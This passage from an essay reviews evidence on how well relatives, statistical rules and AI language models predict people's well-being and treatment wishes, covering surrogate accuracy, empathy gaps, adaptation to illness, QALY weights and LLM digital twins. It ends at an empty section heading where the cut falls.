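Batteux and colleagues also found that people don't always act on their predictions. Participants accepted treatment for their partner at odds about 5 percentage points worse than they thought the partner would accept. So a surrogate could know exactly what the patient wanted and still choose something else, perhaps out of fear of losing them. A machine that always acted on its welfare model would avoid this error, even if the model was no more accurate than the surrogate's predictions.

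### Would guessing the majority answer do as well?

If 90% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who knows nothing about a particular patient can be right 90% of the time by always predicting refusal. A surrogate's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless we compare it with the accuracy of this strategy.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler compared surrogates' predictions with those of a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule, which was the same for everyone, predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no numbers, the team went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms. The rule was right in 78.5% of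 cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because the scenarios the team could use were easier than the rest. An earlier study by Smucker and colleagues found similar results, with 75% for a statistical rule and 74% for surrogates.

Such rules were forerunners of today's machine predictors of patients' wishes. The rules are as accurate as relatives on average, but a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone can never identify a patient whose wishes are unusual. We might expect relatives to do better at this because they know the patient.

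*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* gives some reason to doubt that people can predict others' choices well. The study compared 200 patients' answers with their surrogates' predictions. In one scenario, where the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates predicted only one of the five refusals.

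Researchers often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to separate real knowledge from agreement that would occur anyway:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match if each surrogate were paired with a random patient. In this scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so chance agreement was 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951. Kappa was therefore (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across all four scenarios the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18, and in one scenario it was −0.02.

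Kappa can be unstable when almost everybody gives the same answer, as in the drug scenario, where it depends on a handful of people. But it was lowest in the scenario about joining a particular type of clinical trial, where opinion was most evenly split. Few relatives would have discussed such a trial beforehand, so they may know more about a person's wishes on familiar treatments.

The ministry's assistant could predict most people's wishes correctly just by knowing what is popular. Its average accuracy would be high, but it could still be wrong about nearly everyone with unusual needs, and somebody else's judgment often matters most for these people.

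### Patients change their minds

Even a perfect surrogate would not score 100% if patients gave different answers on different days. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) noted that policies encouraging people to record their wishes in advance assume that these wishes are stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Changes in health, mood and understanding of the illness seemed to be important causes.

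These figures understate how consistent patients are at any one time, because anyone who changed their mind even once counts as unstable. Among the better studies, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their minds. In one study with only two interviews over six years, fewer than a quarter did.

Suppose, for illustration, that patients have a settled preference, that their yes-or-no answers sometimes depart from it at random, and that they give the same answer on two occasions 80% of the time. Each answer then matches the settled preference about 89% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. A surrogate who always knew the settled preference would match the patient's answers 89% of the time. A surrogate who matched them 68% of the time would be right about the settled preference 73% of the time. In this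 example, unstable answers explain some of the surrogate's apparent errors, but not most of them.

The calculation assumes that changes are random. If people come to want different things as they become ill, a surrogate could correctly predict what a person says while healthy and still choose wrongly for them later. Recording people's wishes more carefully would not solve this, because the recorded wishes would be out of date.

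### Deciding as a family

Combining several people's judgments should cancel out some of their errors, as it does with ratings of well-being. *Surrogate Decision Making* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014) tested this with 64 Swiss families. One member of each family said whether they would want treatment in 24 imagined situations, and the others predicted the answers, first separately and then as a group.

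A randomly chosen family member was right 67% of the time, the surrogate the patient would have chosen 68%, and the surrogate the law would have appointed 70%. Families that discussed each case and decided together were right 71% of the time, and a majority vote of the separate predictions was right 72% of the time. No method was reliably better than the others.

Voting can improve accuracy only to a limited extent in such small groups. If three relatives were each right 67% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 75% of the time. The families in the study had about three surrogates each and achieved part of this gain. Some had an even number, which can produce ties, and relatives probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, with most methods they leaned towards predicting that the patient would want treatment. Their predictions were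 right about 85% of the time when most patients wanted treatment, 70% when most refused it and 60% when patients were divided.

How tied votes were counted mattered more than the choice of method. Votes were tied in 17% of cases, and Frey and colleagues counted these as decisions against treatment. Counting them as decisions for treatment would have lowered the accuracy of voting to 64%, because it would have added to the existing tendency to predict treatment.

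Families may have good reasons to decide together even if it doesn't make them more accurate. In a separate survey by the same team, people liked a surrogate the patient had chosen best, then a shared family decision. They liked a statistical rule least, although such rules predict patients' wishes about as well as relatives do. People seem to care about who decides for them as well as whether the decision is right.

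### How far the medical figures apply

Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, reviewed 25 studies and agreed that surrogates predict patients' wishes poorly. But she cautioned that the studies vary in quality and their findings may not apply to other people or situations. She recommended standard scenarios, more than one way of collecting data, and more attention to how surrogates reach their decisions.

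Imagined cases could make surrogates look better or worse than they are. Shalowitz and colleagues (2007) suspected that relatives would do worse in a real emergency, when they are grieving and have to take in complicated medical facts. But decisions about comas and ventilators are unlike most decisions people make for each other, because they are rare and the relative never finds out whether the choice was right. A husband choosing a restaurant has seen his wife's reactions to hundreds of meals and can ask her if he is still unsure. The 68% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well people look after each other in everyday life, though it may be a better guide to how well they would choose among unfamiliar options for someone who can't reply.

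The measures in this field answer different questions, so their results can't be ranked on a single scale.

| Measure | Typical result | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between self-ratings and informants' ratings of well-being | Correlation of 0.42, or 64% of pairs in the right order | Whether judges know who is better off | Which option would help a particular person; mistakes that the judge and the person share |
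| Ickes's video method | About 20% for strangers, 30–35% for close friends and spouses | Whether people follow each other's thoughts and feelings during a conversation | How well someone's life is going, or what would improve it |
| Predictions of a partner's tastes and opinions | Correlations of 0.33 to 0.68 without asking, 0.81 after asking | Whether judges know what one person prefers among familiar things | Whether getting those things would make the person better off; preferences about unfamiliar options |
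| Surrogates' predictions of treatment choices | 68% correct | How often relatives predict a stated choice correctly | Whether they know the individual or only the usual answer; what the patient would want once ill |
| Cohen's kappa for those predictions | −0.02 to 0.18 in the stroke scenarios | Whether surrogates know more than the usual answer | How much harm the wrong predictions would do |

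## Which mistakes about others' well-being do most people share?

Averaging many judgments removes individual errors but not shared ones, such as relatives' tendency to predict that a patient would want treatment. So when one judgment covers many people, the direction of the errors can matter more than their size.

### Shared bias and individual scatter

Suppose a welfare model estimates how much each of *n* people would gain from a policy. The error for person *i* has two parts:

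error*ᵢ* = *b* + *sᵢ*

Here *b* is the shared bias, which is the same for everybody, and *sᵢ* is the part peculiar to that person. The individual parts average zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how widely they scatter. If they are independent of one another, the mean squared error of the estimated average gain is

MSE = *b*² + σ²/*n*

A larger *n* shrinks only the second term. The table compares two models that are equally accurate about any one person. The typical error is the square root of the MSE.

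| People affected | Shared bias 2, scatter 2 | Shared bias 0, scatter 2.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 4 = 8 (typical error 2.83) | 0 + 8 = 8 (typical error 2.83) |
| 10,000 | 4 + 0.0004 = 4.0004 (typical error 2.00) | 0 + 0.0008 = 0.0008 (typical error 0.03) |

If a policy made ten thousand people worse off by an average of 1 point, the biased model would estimate an average gain of 1 point. Applying the model to more people would make the labour ministry more confident in the wrong answer.

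This is one reason an assistant could match a husband's accuracy and still be a worse guide to policy. Ten thousand husbands each have their own quirks. One thinks everybody would be happier outdoors, another that nobody really minds a long commute, and these quirks mostly cancel across the population. If a single assistant judges all ten thousand wives, its quirks are the same every time, so they become part of *b*.

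The biases that psychologists have found can also change which option looks best, because they make people underestimate some harms and overestimate others.

### Underestimating pain, thirst and rejection

People who are comfortable tend to underestimate how much pain, hunger or fear would affect them. Psychologists call this error an empathy gap, even when people make it about their own future selves. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues argue in *Changing Places* (2013) that people carry the error over to their judgments of others. To judge someone in a different emotional situation, people first imagine their own reaction and then adjust for how the other person differs from them. Even a perfect adjustment for those differences would not correct a mistake about their own reaction.

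In a 2003 study at a university gym, Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people to read about three hikers lost without food or water. Some people read the story just before at least 20 minutes of hard exercise, and others just after. Before exercise, 57% thought the hikers would find thirst more unpleasant than hunger, compared with 88% after exercise. The share who thought the hikers would regret leaving water behind more than food was 52% before exercise and 82% after.

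People's predictions about themselves shifted just as much, and once the researchers accounted for these, nothing else they measured helped explain the predictions about the hikers. The hikers' situation was the same in both cases, so the two groups could not both be right, but we can't tell from the experiment which was closer to the truth because nobody asked real lost hikers. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, also found that people project their thirst onto others, especially when the thirst is strong and they have not been able to quench it.

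People use themselves as a model even for things that could never happen to them. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to imagine the feelings of either a man treated for testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died at birth. Women reading about the man and men reading about the woman still said they put themselves in that person's place to a substantial degree. About half the students listed a similar experience of their own, such as "Serious flu" or a boyfriend who cheated.

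O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) found that people standing outside in a Michigan winter were more likely than people indoors to think that a lost hiker would suffer most from the cold, but only if the hiker shared their politics. Officials may therefore project their own comfort less onto people they see as very different from themselves, though that doesn't mean they judge such people more accurately.

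The same gap exists for social pain. Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald studied it using Cyberball, a computer game in which participants believe they are throwing a ball to other people, who may leave them out. In one experiment, described in Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011), a second participant watched the game and estimated how much being left out had hurt. Observers who thought they were on a different team underestimated the pain, while those who thought they were on the same team judged it about correctly. People also underestimated their own past pain. A week after being left out, they remembered their mood as better than they had reported at the time.

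In another of the experiments, middle-school teachers played the computer game for a few minutes and then read about a boy bullying a girl. Teachers whom the other players had left out thought the bullying hurt her more. They also wanted the school to give her more support and punish the boy more severely.

McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein apply the idea to the law on torture. The people who decide whether an interrogation tactic is too harsh are unlikely to be in pain, hungry or afraid at the time. McDonnell and her co-authors argue that such people will systematically underestimate how severe the tactics are and define torture too narrowly. Officials who set benefit penalties have a similar problem, since few of them will be hungry when they estimate how bad it is to run out of money for food.

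### Overestimating the misery of illness

When people imagine living with a lasting illness, they usually make the opposite mistake and expect too much suffering. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people with kidney failure to 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients needed a machine to filter their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours each time. For a week, everyone rated their current mood several times a day on a handheld computer, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

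The patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's averaged 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, so any real gap was probably small. But when the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they expected to feel bad more than good, predicting an average mood of −0.38, although the patients mostly felt good.

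Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and the more cheerful ones may have been more likely to volunteer. Riis and colleagues checked this by giving a short questionnaire to patients who had declined. Those patients rated their typical mood at 0.74, about the same as the participants' average.

Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *What Would It Be Like for Me and for You?*, found the same pattern for other conditions, including diabetes, asthma and epilepsy. They questioned 80 people who had a condition and 80 who did not. On a scale from 1 to 9, healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 on average and guessed that people with one of the conditions would be at 3.9, but those people reported 5.9 (averages from the Happier Lives Institute's 2022 review, *Affective forecasting*). Healthy people therefore expected a gap of 2.4 points when the real one was 0.4.

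Personal experience seems to help only partly. People who had a condition themselves guessed more accurately, but they too overestimated how much illness reduced other people's happiness. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study in which new mothers felt more empathy for other new mothers than pregnant women did, but were no better at working out what those mothers were thinking.

In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (2009), Walsh and Ayton asked people, nearly all of them students, to imagine a diagnosis of kidney disease and predict their happiness a year later. The average prediction was 3.83, with a standard deviation of 1.72. Ten real patients had averaged 6.5. If 6.5 is right for the students too, their shared bias is −2.67, and the standard deviation is the scatter around it. By the formula above, a single student's forecast would typically be wrong by 3.2 points, and the average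 of ten thousand forecasts would still be wrong by 2.7. Ten patients are too few to estimate the bias precisely.

Telling people how patients rated their own happiness helped surprisingly little. When students read the description of the disease and learned that patients rated their happiness at 6.5, their average prediction rose only to 4.36, a fifth of the way to the patients' rating. Students who saw the rating but weren't told the illness predicted 5.69. In later experiments, Walsh and Ayton found that it made no difference whether people were told such a rating came from ten patients or a thousand.

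Because people share these errors, they can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Empathic forecasting* (2009) found that people's predictions of how others would feel were closer to what those others predicted for themselves than to what they later felt. Studies of surrogate decision-making can't detect errors that patients and relatives share, because they score relatives' answers against what patients imagine they would want.

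### Giving too much weight to what is easy to see

Outsiders also misjudge the effect of where people live in this way. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does living in California make people happy?*, asked 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of someone similar to themselves in one of the two regions. Satisfaction was the same in both regions, but students expected Californians to be more satisfied, by about 0.6 points on an 11-point scale according to the Happier Lives Institute.

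They were thinking mainly of the climate and the cultural opportunities. Californians were happier with their weather, but it mattered less to their overall lives than outsiders assumed. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that people give too much weight to differences that are distinctive and easy to observe. This is focalism again, applied to a place instead of an event. It is a particular problem when comparing policies, because a list of policies shows how they differ but leaves out everything in people's lives that would stay the same.

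People who give too much weight to visible problems may give too little to less visible ones. The Happier Lives Institute reports a study by Schroeder and Epley (2020) in which charity donors predicted how homeless people would rate their own needs on a scale from 1 to 10. The donors predicted 8.84 for physical needs, such as food and shelter, and 6.81 for psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5. The donors were nearly right about physical needs, so a charity that checked only those estimates would have missed their error about psychological needs.

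People can also misjudge which of two conditions is worse for well-being. According to research cited by the Happier Lives Institute, people adapt more readily to a physical disability such as paraplegia than to depression, but most people expect the reverse. A paralysed person can think about other things for hours, whereas depression affects mood directly. A health service that ranked conditions by popular opinion would therefore probably spend too little on depression.

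### Do patients really feel as well as they report?

All this evidence depends on patients' reports, and there are reasons to doubt them. A patient whose standards have fallen may call "very pleasant" what a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Healthy people's gloomy forecasts might then be closer to the truth.

Riis and colleagues could not rule this out in their own study but thought it unlikely. In related work, they had found that the gap between patients and healthy people was larger when the points on the scale were clearly defined. The gap also persisted on scales that a change of standards should not affect.

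*It must be awful for them* suggests that when patients and healthy people rate the same illness differently, neither group need be making a simple mistake. People judge a situation by comparing it with their own, and differences close to their own situation seem larger than distant ones. Someone with moderately severe lung disease would see a milder case as an improvement, while a healthy person would see it as a loss, so their ratings could differ even if they agreed on all the facts about the illness.

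Another finding from the dialysis study casts doubt on whether patients had adapted completely. When patients imagined never having had kidney disease, they estimated that their mood would average 1.16, compared with 0.61 in a typical week. Riis and colleagues treat this as a mistake because the healthy people's mood averaged only 0.83. They suggest that patients were imagining the joy of being cured, which would fade.

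But if patients' standards had fallen, 1.16 could be a fair estimate of good health on their new scale. Dialysis would then lower their well-being by about 0.55 points. Healthy people expected a drop of 1.05, from 0.67 for their own typical week to −0.38 for life on dialysis. So even if the patients are right about how much they have lost, healthy people expect a loss about twice as large.

Studies that follow the same people over time also suggest that adaptation is incomplete. Happier Lives Institute cites Lucas (2007), which found that disability can lead to long-term declines in well-being. It also describes a study of kidney transplant patients, who expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher out of 100 a year after the operation. They rated the improvement at only 15 points, so they had overestimated the benefit by two thirds. But if they had fully adapted to dialysis,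 a transplant should have made little difference.

After the transplant, patients also remembered their earlier quality of life as much worse than they had rated it at the time. Their memories may have been wrong, or they may have rated their lives more generously while they were ill.

How well people adapt also depends on whether they expect the condition to last. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed people for six months after a colostomy, an operation that redirects the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients whose colostomy was permanent became more satisfied with their lives than those whose colostomy might be reversed. A welfare model that predicted satisfaction from physical health alone would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

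Both sides of the dispute are probably partly right. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a review of possible errors by both groups, concluded that patients misreport their well-being and healthy people mispredict how illness would affect them. Most of the evidence agrees on the direction of the shared bias, so a ministry could tell which way to adjust its estimates, but because both groups make errors, it is hard to say by how much.

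### Health policy based on the public's guesses

Health economists already use judgments of this kind to compare treatments. They often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which multiply each year of life by a weight for the person's health. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. To set the weights in between, researchers commonly describe health states to members of the public and ask how good or bad each one would be. Most respondents have never been in the states they are valuing.

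In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, which Riis and colleagues cite, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public guessed 0.39. Suppose a health service used these figures as weights and could afford only one of two treatments. The first would give a dying patient ten more years on dialysis. The second would give someone ten years in full health instead of ten years on dialysis.

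| Treatment | QALYs gained, patients' weight | QALYs gained, public's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years of life on dialysis | 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 | 10 × 0.39 = 3.9 |
| Ten years in full health instead of on dialysis | 10 × (1 − 0.56) = 4.4 | 10 × (1 − 0.39) = 6.1 |

The service would extend the dying patient's life if it used the patients' weight, but would pay for the cure if it used the public's. If the patients' weight is right, the public's error of 0.17 undervalues the life extension and overvalues the cure by the same amount, which is enough to reverse the decision. Sick and disabled people lose out from this error whenever the choice is between keeping them alive and making someone else healthy.

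The Happier Lives Institute argues that researchers should instead ask people who have an illness how they feel. But if dialysis patients are in nearly as good a mood as healthy people, a health service that cared only about mood would have little reason to cure them, except to help them live longer. Most patients would presumably still want the cure, since they expected to be happier without kidney disease.

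Riis and colleagues point out that people also care about meaning, achievement and identity, and may fear illness for those reasons. Economists use "decision utility" for roughly what preference fulfilment measures, and "experience utility" for momentary feeling. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) consider what role each should play in public policy. Relying on decision utility alone would build healthy people's mistakes about illness into the policy.

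The labour ministry's assistant would need similar weights for being unemployed, doing a dull job and losing benefits. If it took them from people who had never been through these things, the same mistakes would affect the scores of all hundred thousand policies.

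## Do AI systems judge people's well-being better than people do?

An AI system need not share all of these mistakes. It has learned from far more text about illness and unemployment than any official could read, including accounts by people who have lived through them. The limited evidence so far suggests that AI systems predict patients' treatment choices at least as well as relatives do. But much of their accuracy comes from general patterns in what people are like, and they capture surprisingly little of what makes one person different from another.

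### Estimating life satisfaction

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 64,000 World Values Survey respondents, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The models received a profile of each person, with details such as income, health, work, religion and how free the person felt, and estimated the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The team also fitted regressions (simple statistical formulas) to most of the survey answers and tested them on the rest.

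The regressions were off by 1.37 points on average, and the language models by 1.57 (GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3) to 1.80 (Gemma 3). An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gives the standard deviation of people's real answers as 2.28. If those answers followed a bell curve, someone who read no profiles and guessed the overall average for everyone would be off by about 1.8 points. Gemma did little better than that, partly because its estimates averaged 6.0 when the real average was 7.0.

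The models were particularly poor at estimating differences in satisfaction between countries. Among people with similar incomes, health and other characteristics, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, although the profiles named each person's country. They missed the high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, and most of the low satisfaction of Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which probably supply less of the text that models learn from.

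The researchers told one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction. This improved its estimates for four African countries, though a gap remained. It also unintentionally changed the model's estimates for Latin America.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people in September 2026. In the survey, life satisfaction rose by 0.217 points with each step up a ten-step income ladder. The models' estimates rose by 0.239 to 0.284 points, so they had the right pattern but slightly exaggerated it. The older models understated the increase, but the 2025 study compared people who were alike in other respects, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

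But the new models' estimates varied far too little. Among people at the same income level, the standard deviation of actual life satisfaction averaged 2.17 points. The standard deviation of the models' estimates ranged from 0.86 points (GPT) to 1.64 points (Gemini), which is 60% to 24% lower.

Neither study asked people to make the same estimates from the same profiles, so neither shows whether the models beat human judges. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which a language model combined with other machine learning outperformed expert raters at predicting life satisfaction from people's writing about themselves. Relatives might do better than the experts because they know the person.

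### Whom a compressed model misjudges

A narrow spread isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgment. Someone who knows only a few facts about a stranger should guess close to the average, because those facts leave out much of what makes people satisfied or dissatisfied. If a judge's estimates correlate with the true values at *r*, they have the smallest squared error when

SD of estimates = *r* × SD of true values

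A judge with a correlation of 0.4 should therefore show only 40% of the real spread, about what GPT-5.6 Luna showed. Powdthavee found that regressions also compress people's answers.

Harm arises when someone treats the estimates as people's actual life satisfaction. Suppose life satisfaction follows a bell curve with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.2, and the labour ministry offers extra help to everyone below 4. About 860 people in 10,000 qualify. If the assistant's estimates have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.88, only about 3 in 10,000 fall below 4, and the ministry would conclude that almost nobody was in serious trouble.

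A model whose predictions cluster near the average misjudges people far from the average most. In the 2025 study, every method made its largest errors about people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or lower, who are the people a ministry would most want to find, and its smallest about people who rated it between 6 and 8. The language models showed this pattern more strongly than the regressions did.

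Stretching the estimates to match the real spread would put about the right number of people below 4, but many of them would be the wrong people, because the model would still lack the information needed to tell who belongs there. With a correlation of 0.4, stretching would raise the mean squared error from 84% to 120% of the variance in people's satisfaction, which is worse than the 100% from guessing the average for everyone.

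The models' estimates do roughly reflect which groups vary more in life satisfaction. Life satisfaction varies more among poor people than among most richer ones, and its standard deviation is 25% higher among unemployed people than among employed people. All six models reproduced the direction of both patterns. Powdthavee suggests using such estimates to decide where researchers most need to check with real people. That seems sensible, but it is a much more modest use than deciding whom to help.

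### Estimating what a policy would change

A model can estimate accurately who is satisfied and still be wrong about what would make them more satisfied. Powdthavee took 2,000 profiles and varied only income, across all ten levels. Claude Sonnet 5's estimate of life satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per level. Its estimates for different people rose more with income, by 0.262 points per level, as we would expect if richer people also have better health and better jobs. But the survey can't show whether 0.154 is right, because nobody in it reported their satisfaction at two incomes.

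Randomized experiments can be used to check AI judgments. Powdthavee cites a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues as evidence that language models can rank the effects of social-science experiments but misjudge how large the effects are. A ranking may be enough to choose between two job-training schemes that cost the same, but a ministry weighing training against cash also needs the effect sizes.

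Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested how models handle ideas that are new to them. They gave the four older models fake research papers claiming that one absurd habit, such as listening to unicorn voices, made people more satisfied and that another, such as having a dinosaur companion, made them less satisfied. They then asked about habits in between, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. Three models' estimates of satisfaction changed gradually as the wording moved from one habit to the other, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's changed much less.

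A person who believed the papers might reason the same way, so this isn't clearly a mistake. But it suggests how a model could misjudge a new policy. If the ministry's assistant describes an untested scheme in words usually used for successful ones, it may score the scheme highly because of the wording alone.

### Predicting what patients want

Researchers have directly compared AI systems with the people who would otherwise make treatment choices. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers built one predictor from demographic facts, another from information likely to be in medical records, and a third that also used the person's other preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than those people's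 partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

That is only slightly above the 68% that earlier studies found for surrogates, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often always giving the most common answer would have been right. Still, beating partners on the same question is better evidence than comparing percentages from different studies.

General-purpose language models have reached similar figures. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy after seeing some of a patient's other choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which seems to describe an earlier version of this work, used 50 synthetic patients based on real people's choices.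 Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the 70% figure came from data on patients with similar preferences. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could recognize an unusual patient.

Language models sometimes fail to use the information they are given about a person. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's moral decisions hardly helped them predict that person's other decisions of the same kind. A small neural network fitted separately to each person's 20 decisions was right 82% of the time. So a person's past choices can reveal a good deal about their values, but showing those choices to a language model may not be the best way to use them.

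A model may also acknowledge what a patient wants but give it little weight. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on two medical cases, adding patient statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models always acknowledged the statement, but on a scale of how aggressive the recommended treatment was, their advice moved by only 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. It moved in the expected direction 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

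Nobody knows how much the advice should have changed, and a model that swung from one extreme to the other would be alarming. The numbers are also rough because they come from only two cases. But a patient who reads "given your preference for quality of life" may reasonably assume that the preference changed the advice, when it may have had very little effect.

### Can a predictor know one patient?

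Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on a patient's own writings and records to predict what that patient would want after losing the ability to decide. They accept that nobody could fully check its predictions. An incapacitated patient can't confirm them, and if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask later. Even a patient who recovers may have changed their mind. Earp and colleagues would therefore test the system on imagined cases, as researchers do when they test relatives' predictions, and on people about to lose capacity.

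Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a system adds nothing useful. If the patient once wrote about life support, the family should read the original message, with its date and context. If the patient wrote nothing relevant, the model will base its answer on what people in general want, but the answer will sound specific to the patient. Marchegiani would rather have AI search the patient's records and show the family the relevant passages word for word.

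This is a good argument against hiding the evidence behind a prediction, but that evidence may consist of many weak clues. A hundred remarks about hospitals, pain and independence might together help predict a person's wishes about life support, even if each one reveals almost nothing alone. Statistical methods are good at combining so many weak clues, which people do badly. Researchers have studied whether current AI systems can do this for one individual, but more thoroughly outside medicine than within it.

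### Do digital twins resemble their humans?

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, based on information about that person. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from about 2,000 Americans so that others could build and test such twins. In an early test, the twins' answers were 72% accurate. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with about 82% accuracy, so the twins seemed to reach 88% of the highest accuracy possible.

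Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then asked the same people new questions and compared each person's answers with their twin's, across 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so a twin's answer of 6 scores 83% if the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the personal information helped.

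| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only two percentage points higher than the model scored without any information about the person. Their correlation of 0.20 means that they would put two people in the right order about 56% of the time. Relatives do so 64% of the time for well-being, though most of the twins' questions were about other things, such as whether someone would share a news article.

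Newer models did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the highest correlation for any version was 0.23. A conventional machine-learning method stayed below 0.29, even though it was trained on up to 650 other participants' answers to the same new questions. Part of the difficulty may be that 500 survey answers do not reveal much about how someone will answer an unrelated question.

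Park and colleagues, whom Peng and colleagues discuss, built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a much higher correlation, but they compared one person's answers across many questions rather than many people's answers to one question. Comparing one person's answers is closer to what an optimizer needs, but a twin can score well on that measure just by predicting popular answers.

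Shopping decisions give a more direct test of individual choice. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) had models predict whether 30 people would buy each of 20 products at a stated price. GPT-5.4 nano was right 56% to 57% of the time when given a person's full survey answers, and 62% to 63% of the time when given only the answers to seven questions about thrift and taste in brands, with rules for using them. That was still well below people's own consistency, since they gave the same answer on two occasions 85% of the time. The result supports the middle case in the dispute over patients, because the seven answers together helped even though none of them mentioned the products.

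A model can also have a low average error without using much information about the person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. On a five-point scale for openness to new experiences, Gemma's average error was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. These were old models and the sample was small, but it would be useful to test any welfare model with and without information about the person. If its errors are no larger without that information, its accuracy is not evidence that it understands the person.

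Averages matter more than individuals for policy, but the twins' average answer also differed from the human average, by 0.35 standard deviations across the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues point out that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. Simulating more twins would not reduce this error, because the twins share the same bias.

Some of these biases favour technology. The twins rated hiring by algorithm as more acceptable, and targeted online advertising as less intrusive, than the people they simulated did. If the labour ministry tested an automated job-placement scheme on simulated citizens, it would probably overestimate how much real citizens would like it. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, who are less likely to need the ministry's help.

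Twins could instead supplement a survey of real people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) shows that the possible reduction in survey size depends on how well each twin's answers correlate with those of the person it models, even if the twins' averages match the people's. In the simplest case, a correlation of *r* reduces the number of people needed by a fraction *r*². With *r* = 0.2, a survey of 1,000 people would shrink by 4%, to about 960.

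### Learning from people who make mistakes

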